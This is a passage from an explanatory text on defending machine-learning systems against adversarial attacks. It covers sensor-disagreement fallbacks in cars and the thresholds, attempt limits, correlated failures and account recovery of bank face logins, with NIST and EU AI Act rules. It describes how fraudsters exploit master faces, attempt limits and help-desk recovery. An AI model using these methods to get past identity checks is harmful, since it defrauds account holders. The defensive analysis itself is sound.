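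Certification takes 666 classifications per picture. Normal use can need as few as 36, but even that means 720 a second for a camera taking 20 pictures a second. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. The usual guarantee also requires the correct label and an unaltered picture, so it measures performance in a test, but a car can't use it to decide whether to trust the sign in front of it. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this problem by certifying recovery for pictures that may already contain a patch.

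Saxena and colleagues tested only digital patches, on pictures that already showed a sign. The guarantee therefore does not cover a poster that makes the car detect a sign where there is none.

### Slowing down when sensors disagree

When a car's sensors disagree and it can't tell which is right, it needs a safe way to continue. Sato and colleagues recommend monitoring whether each sensor still works, since a laser that erases objects leaves an unusual pattern of random points. They also suggest that the car slow down, as human drivers should when they can't see clearly.

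Slowing early helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs only about 5 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing also gives the sensors more time to produce a correct reading, which makes it harder to hide an object from them. A false sign also has more chances to fool the sensors, but an unnecessary stop does less harm at low speed.

Rain, dirt and low sun also make sensors disagree, so attacks will cause almost none of the slowdowns that disagreement triggers. If a fleet drives a million kilometres a day and its sensors disagree once every 10,000 kilometres, there will be 100 slowdowns a day. At that rate, gradual slowdowns with warning lights are tolerable, but emergency stops would probably cause collisions. An attacker can also trigger slowdowns to block a road, so a car should return to normal driving once its sensors agree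 again.

The right fallback depends on the machine. A household robot can put down what it is holding and ask its owner. A drone can hover only as long as its battery lasts, and landing at the nearest marked spot may be what the attacker wants. Its designer should choose landing places in advance that the drone can identify without relying on text or symbols in the camera's view.

Carmakers should test the fallback on the complete vehicle, attacking one sensor at a time and then two together, at several speeds on a closed track. They should repeat the drives without an attack in rain, at night and with a dirty lens, and count missed and unnecessary braking separately. Otherwise, a car that brakes too readily could get a perfect score against attacks that hide obstacles.

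## Setting thresholds, limiting attempts and combining checks

A bank's login system has to decide whether to let someone in, ask for more evidence or refuse. The right choice depends on the system's error rates in tests, but also on how rare forgeries are, how many attempts the system allows and what happens to the people it stops.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of a bank's million daily logins are forgeries, as in the earlier example with adversarial photographs, but the detector now misses 3% of forgeries and wrongly flags 3% of genuine users. It catches 97 forgeries and stops 29,997 real users, so only about one alarm in 310 is for a forgery.

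If *π* is the share of logins that are forgeries, *m* the share of forgeries missed and *f* the share of genuine users flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

*π*(1 − *m*) / (*π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The same detector gives very different results as *π* changes:

| Forgeries in a million logins | Caught | Genuine users stopped | Alarms for each forgery caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 29,997 | 310 |
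| 1,000 | 970 | 29,970 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 9,700 | 29,700 | 4 |

With 100 forgeries among about a million genuine users, a detector that caught every forgery but wrongly flagged 3% of genuine users would raise about 301 alarms for each forgery. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about 11. When attacks are rare, a buyer should therefore check the share of genuine users flagged before comparing small differences in the share of attacks missed.

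The bank can also run the detector only on types of login where forgeries are more common. Suppose 20,000 of the million logins come from a new phone, and these include 90 of the 100 forgeries. On these logins, the detector would catch about 87 forgeries and stop about 600 real users, so one alarm in eight would be correct. The bank would miss the ten forgeries among the other logins, and fraudsters who discovered the rule would try to avoid it.

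### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose a looser setting of the same detector misses 10% of forgeries but flags only 0.5% of genuine users. Switching to the stricter setting catches seven more forgeries a day but also stops about 25,000 more genuine users.

If each of those customers phones the bank, at an invented cost of $4 a call, the bank pays about $14,300 for each extra forgery it catches. If they only approve the login on their phone, at a cost of 5 cents, it pays about $180. The stricter setting could therefore be wasteful with phone calls but sensible with login approvals, so the bank should choose its threshold and its response to an alarm together. It also needs calibrated scores, or the threshold may not produce the error rates it expects.

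### When two checks fail together

Suppose a bank uses two checks that each miss 5% of forgeries and reject 3% of real users. If their errors are independent, the rule for combining them has a large effect:

| Rule | Forgeries accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | 3% |
| The user must pass both | 0.25% | 5.9% |
| Passing either is enough | 9.75% | 0.09% |

If two checks each accept 5% of attacks and reject 3% of genuine users, and their errors are independent, requiring both to pass accepts 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05) and rejects 5.9% of genuine users (1 − 0.97 × 0.97). Vendors like to quote the first figure, but it is often wrong because the errors are not independent. One good deepfake, if injected, can defeat both a face matcher and a liveness check. Two deepfake detectors may also have been trained on the same public datasets and miss fakes from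 the same new generator.

Suppose 4% of all forgeries come from a new generator that neither check can detect. Each check misses only about 1% of the other forgeries, so each misses about 5% overall. Used together, they miss about 4%, which is hardly better than one check alone and 16 times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. If every fraudster switches to the new generator, both checks will miss every forgery.

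Errors on genuine users also tend to coincide, since a dark room can make both checks fail. Here the overlap helps, because the same people fail both checks and the combined rejection rate stays below 5.9%.

A tester can measure the overlap by sending the same forgeries through both checks and counting those that pass both. Even if none do, the tester needs about 1,200 attempts to show with 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 0.25%. A bank gains more by choosing checks that rely on different evidence, such as a face and a secret key in the customer's phone, because a better deepfake does not help a fraudster copy the key.

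### Counting attempts

At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, a stranger who makes 30 independent attempts has a 0.3% chance of success (1 − 0.9999³⁰) without any forgery. That may be acceptable for one account, but a fraudster who tries once on each of 10,000 accounts has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. Limiting attempts per account would not stop this, so a bank should also count attempts by device and by network address.

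NIST's login rules allow five consecutive failed biometric attempts, or ten if the system has presentation attack detection (PAD) that meets its requirements. After that, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each attempt. It must switch off biometric login after 50 failures, or 100 with PAD. An operator may set lower limits.

At NIST's maximum FMR, a stranger who made a hundred attempts would have about a 1% chance of being accepted at least once. The last 90 attempts would take at least 45 minutes because of the delays. These limits protect much less against forgeries. NIST recommends that the complete system accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks in tests. If a system accepted exactly 7% and each attempt were independent, an impostor would have a 52% chance of being accepted at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts with the same mask are not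 independent, but a fraudster can make them less alike by changing the lighting or the mask.

NIST also advises operators to disregard earlier failures once the user logs in successfully. This keeps Ana's failed attempts from adding up to a lockout, but it could help an attacker who makes nine attempts a day while she logs in every evening. After 30 days the attacker would have made 270 attempts without reaching the limit, and a stranger's face would have had a 2.7% chance of passing at least once. A bank can add a monthly limit that a successful login does not reset.

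### Faces that match many people

The calculation for strangers assumes that an attacker submits arbitrary faces. Researchers have also proposed *master faces*, synthetic faces chosen to match as many people as possible. Later studies found that these worked only on outdated matchers and did no better than ordinary photographs against modern ones that the attacker did not know.

*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* found a situation in which master-face attacks do work. The attacker does not know the victim's face or the threshold, learns only whether each attempt passed, and gets five to 30 attempts. But the attacker knows which commercial service supplies the target's matcher and can buy access to it. In the test on Amazon's service, this access cost about $100.

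The table shows how often the attack matched photographs from a public collection.

| Matcher and FMR | Attempts | Ordinary faces | Master faces | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model, 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.5 times |
| Research model, 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% | 5.2 times |
| Amazon, 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.6 times |
| Amazon, 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.8 times |

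The largest increase, 9.5 times, is the least certain because it comes from very few matches. On a second collection, the same setting gave only a fourfold increase, to 0.040%, or about four of 10,572 faces. On the first collection, ten attempts did worse than five (0.049%). The increases at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 are more reliable because they come from more matches.

The researchers submitted digital images straight to the matchers, with no camera or liveness check, and did not attack any working service. The faces made for Amazon's matcher looked like white men but also matched women and people of other ethnic groups, so a human reviewer would have noticed many of the mismatches. For a bank with good PAD and injection attack detection, master faces are a smaller worry than a deepfake of the person being impersonated. They matter more to a service that relies on the matcher alone.

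Such a service should allow fewer attempts. With Amazon's matcher at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, reducing the limit from 30 attempts to five cut the attack's success rate from 0.817% to 0.143%. The risk is higher if the system searches a list of people instead of checking one claimed identity. If a door compares each visitor with 100 employees, and matches with different employees are independent, 30 attempts at the success rates in the table's last row would open it about 26% of the time with ordinary faces and 56% of the time with master faces.

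Keeping the supplier's name secret helps somewhat. Master faces prepared on a different model succeeded against Amazon's matcher 0.468% of the time within 30 attempts, and did no better than ordinary faces within five attempts. But privacy rules often require companies to tell people who handles their data, and suppliers like to name their customers. An operator can avoid advertising the supplier unnecessarily, but it should set its attempt limits as if attackers knew the name. Suppliers could also add a little random noise to the scores they return, which the researchers expect would make the attack harder.

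### Responding to a doubtful score

A system can use two thresholds, accepting high scores, refusing very low ones and asking for more evidence in between. The bank has several ways to handle the scores in between:

| Response | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Bad light, a blurred picture | Gives a forger another attempt |
| Second factor, such as a code | The attacker has only the face | A fraudster can trick the customer into revealing the code |
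| Device-bound key | Existing customers with a registered phone | New applicants have no key, and phones get lost |
| Human review | Few cases, with other evidence to examine | Slow, and people miss good fakes |
| Refusal | Strong evidence of an attack, or high losses | Locks out genuine users |

Before a retry, the app should ask the customer to change something, such as turning on a lamp or cleaning the lens, but it should not reveal the score or which check failed. If a forgery has a 5% chance of passing each time, allowing three independent attempts instead of one raises its chance of passing at least once to about 14%.

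The second factor should be something that an attacker cannot copy from the internet. Adding a voice check to a face check may not meet this requirement, because a public video may supply both samples. Codes are better, but NIST does not count codes that users type in as phishing-resistant, because a fake website can pass them on to the real one. A cryptographic key can avoid this problem because the phone signs a message tied to the genuine site or connection.

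Some keys stay inside one phone, while others synchronise through a cloud account. A synchronised key is easier to recover after the customer loses a phone, but anyone who takes over the cloud account may be able to copy it. NIST's highest login level requires a key that can't leave its device.

Human review becomes impractical if the detector raises too many alarms. At two minutes each, the 30,094 daily alarms in the first example would take about 1,000 hours to review. Reviewers would see hundreds of genuine customers for every fraudster and might start approving everyone. They should handle a small number of costly cases and examine evidence beyond the picture, such as a recent change of phone or address.

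A refusal should always leave an honest customer with another way in. Otherwise, staff may start making exceptions.

### Account recovery and stolen faces

A fraudster who can't pass the login checks can phone the help desk, pretend to be Ana and claim to have lost her phone. If an employee registers a new phone, the fraudster receives a new key and can perhaps enrol a new face too. If the login accepts one forgery in 10,000 but the help desk accepts one false story in 20, a better face matcher would make no difference, because fraudsters would use the help desk.

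Account recovery is rare enough for a bank to spend more time on each case. If 2% of a million customers lose access each year, the bank has about 55 cases a day, which would take about 18 hours of staff time at 20 minutes each. Staff could call the customer back on a number registered long ago, ask for a saved recovery code, or ask the customer to visit a branch. The bank should also notify every old contact address and wait a day or two before allowing large transfers. It should not let one employee skip these steps, even for a caller who sounds desperate.

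McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous fraud detection to live conversations. An alarm can prompt an employee to be more careful, but the absence of one is no reason to skip the callback.

If someone steals Ana's password or key, the bank can cancel it and issue another, but it can't give her a new face. NIST points out that biometric characteristics are not secrets, since anyone can photograph a face. Some systems transform each stored template so that the operator can cancel it and create a different one after a data breach. NIST considers the availability of such systems limited, and a fraudster with a good photograph of Ana could still use it against the new template.

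After a breach, the bank should therefore replace the keys and check that PAD and injection attack detection still work, instead of just asking customers for another selfie. It can reduce the damage beforehand by comparing faces on each customer's own phone, which NIST recommends because an attack on a central system can affect many more people.

### What NIST requires

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, also known as SP 800-63-4, bind only US government services, but other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. Their volume on login and authentication, from July 2025, separates requirements from recommendations:

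| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Role of biometrics | Use them only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a key, and always offer a non-biometric alternative | Compare samples on the user's device |
| Matching | An FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups, at one fixed threshold | Reject fewer than 5% of genuine comparisons |
| Presentation attacks | PAD for faces | PAD for fingerprints and irises, and fewer than 7% of impostor attacks accepted in tests |
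| Injection attacks | Authenticate the sensor or device before capture if a central system compares the samples | Check the integrity of the sensor and the device |
| Voice | Do not use voice comparison | – |

The FMR limit applies to each demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect accuracy. A matcher with an average FMR of 1 in 20,000 therefore fails if the rate for one group is 1 in 5,000. Because NIST requires one fixed threshold, the operator must set it strictly enough for the group with the highest FMR, and everyone else may face more rejections.

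NIST's ban on voice comparison means a government service can't accept a caller's voice as a login factor, even if it has a good detector for synthetic speech. A private bank still can, but the test results for cloned voices are a good reason to follow NIST's rule.

A separate volume covers identity proofing, the step in which a new applicant shows who they are. NIST's summary of the changes lists new controls against injection attacks and forged media such as deepfakes. NIST applies its requirements to particular threats, including forged documents and media made with AI, and the guidelines have no separate set of controls for AI.

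According to iProov (2025), NIST requires services that check identities at the middle assurance level, remotely and not in real time, to use PAD and analyse media for signs of AI generation. iProov sells such checks, so an operator should confirm the wording in NIST's text before buying a product to meet this requirement.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is more general. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Protection must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve robustness.

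Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate or attack budget, so a vendor's statement that its matcher complies with the article is no substitute for test results. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in the article's provisions and try to connect their legal terms with machine learning research.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements, partly because technical standards were late. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any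 case.

Ana's login is outside the Act's high-risk biometric category. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the list, which includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page places phone unlocking, online bank logins and calls to a bank's customer service outside the category. The category does include a system that compares a recorded voice with a database without the speaker's active involvement.

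Article 15 also mostly does not apply directly to cars. They are among the products that have their own safety legislation, and the EU plans to add corresponding requirements to that legislation later. Other high-risk systems that meet the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but they must still meet its accuracy requirements.

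A European bank should not wait for these dates or assume that the law will set its thresholds. Even where Article 15 does not apply, the bank can ask a supplier for the same information on accuracy, adversarial examples and fallbacks.

### A checklist for acceptance and monitoring

Before accepting a system:

1. Test the exact version, phones, server and settings that customers will use. Check that any certificate for injection attack detection covers them too.
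2. Fix the threshold before the final test. Report false matches for each demographic group, and rejected users by age, phone and lighting. To support an FMR of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, a group needs about 30,000 independent comparisons without a false match.
3. Test every attack in the threat model separately, and report the number of attempts and the worst result.
4. Count people as well as attempts. The revision history of the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) records a 2017 rule that each test subject make five genuine verification attempts. If one person fails all five, that is weaker evidence of a general problem than one failure by each of five people.
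5. Send the same forgeries through all the checks together, and count how many pass the complete system.
6. Calculate the daily number of false alarms from the bank's own traffic. Make sure that staff can handle them, including on a day with twice the usual number.
7. Try to exceed the attempt limits by changing accounts and devices, and by mixing failures with successful logins. Confirm that the app does not reveal scores.
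8. Ask authorised testers to attack account recovery, including by phone. Check that customers without a working camera or a registered phone can still get help.

Once the system is in use:

9. Track rejections, retries and recoveries every week, separately for each phone model and app version. A sudden fall in rejections may mean that someone has loosened a threshold.
10. Submit known forgeries regularly, because ordinary traffic does not show which attacks passed unnoticed. Suppose the bank sends 100 a month and normally misses 3%. An alert at eight or more misses would go off by chance in about 1% of months, but would have a 79% chance of detecting a rise to 10%.
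11. Trace every confirmed fraud back to the scores, the device and any recent recovery. Add new kinds of forgery to the tests.
12. Decide in advance who may change a threshold and what would make the bank switch off face login. Practise the switch to the fallback while the system is still working.
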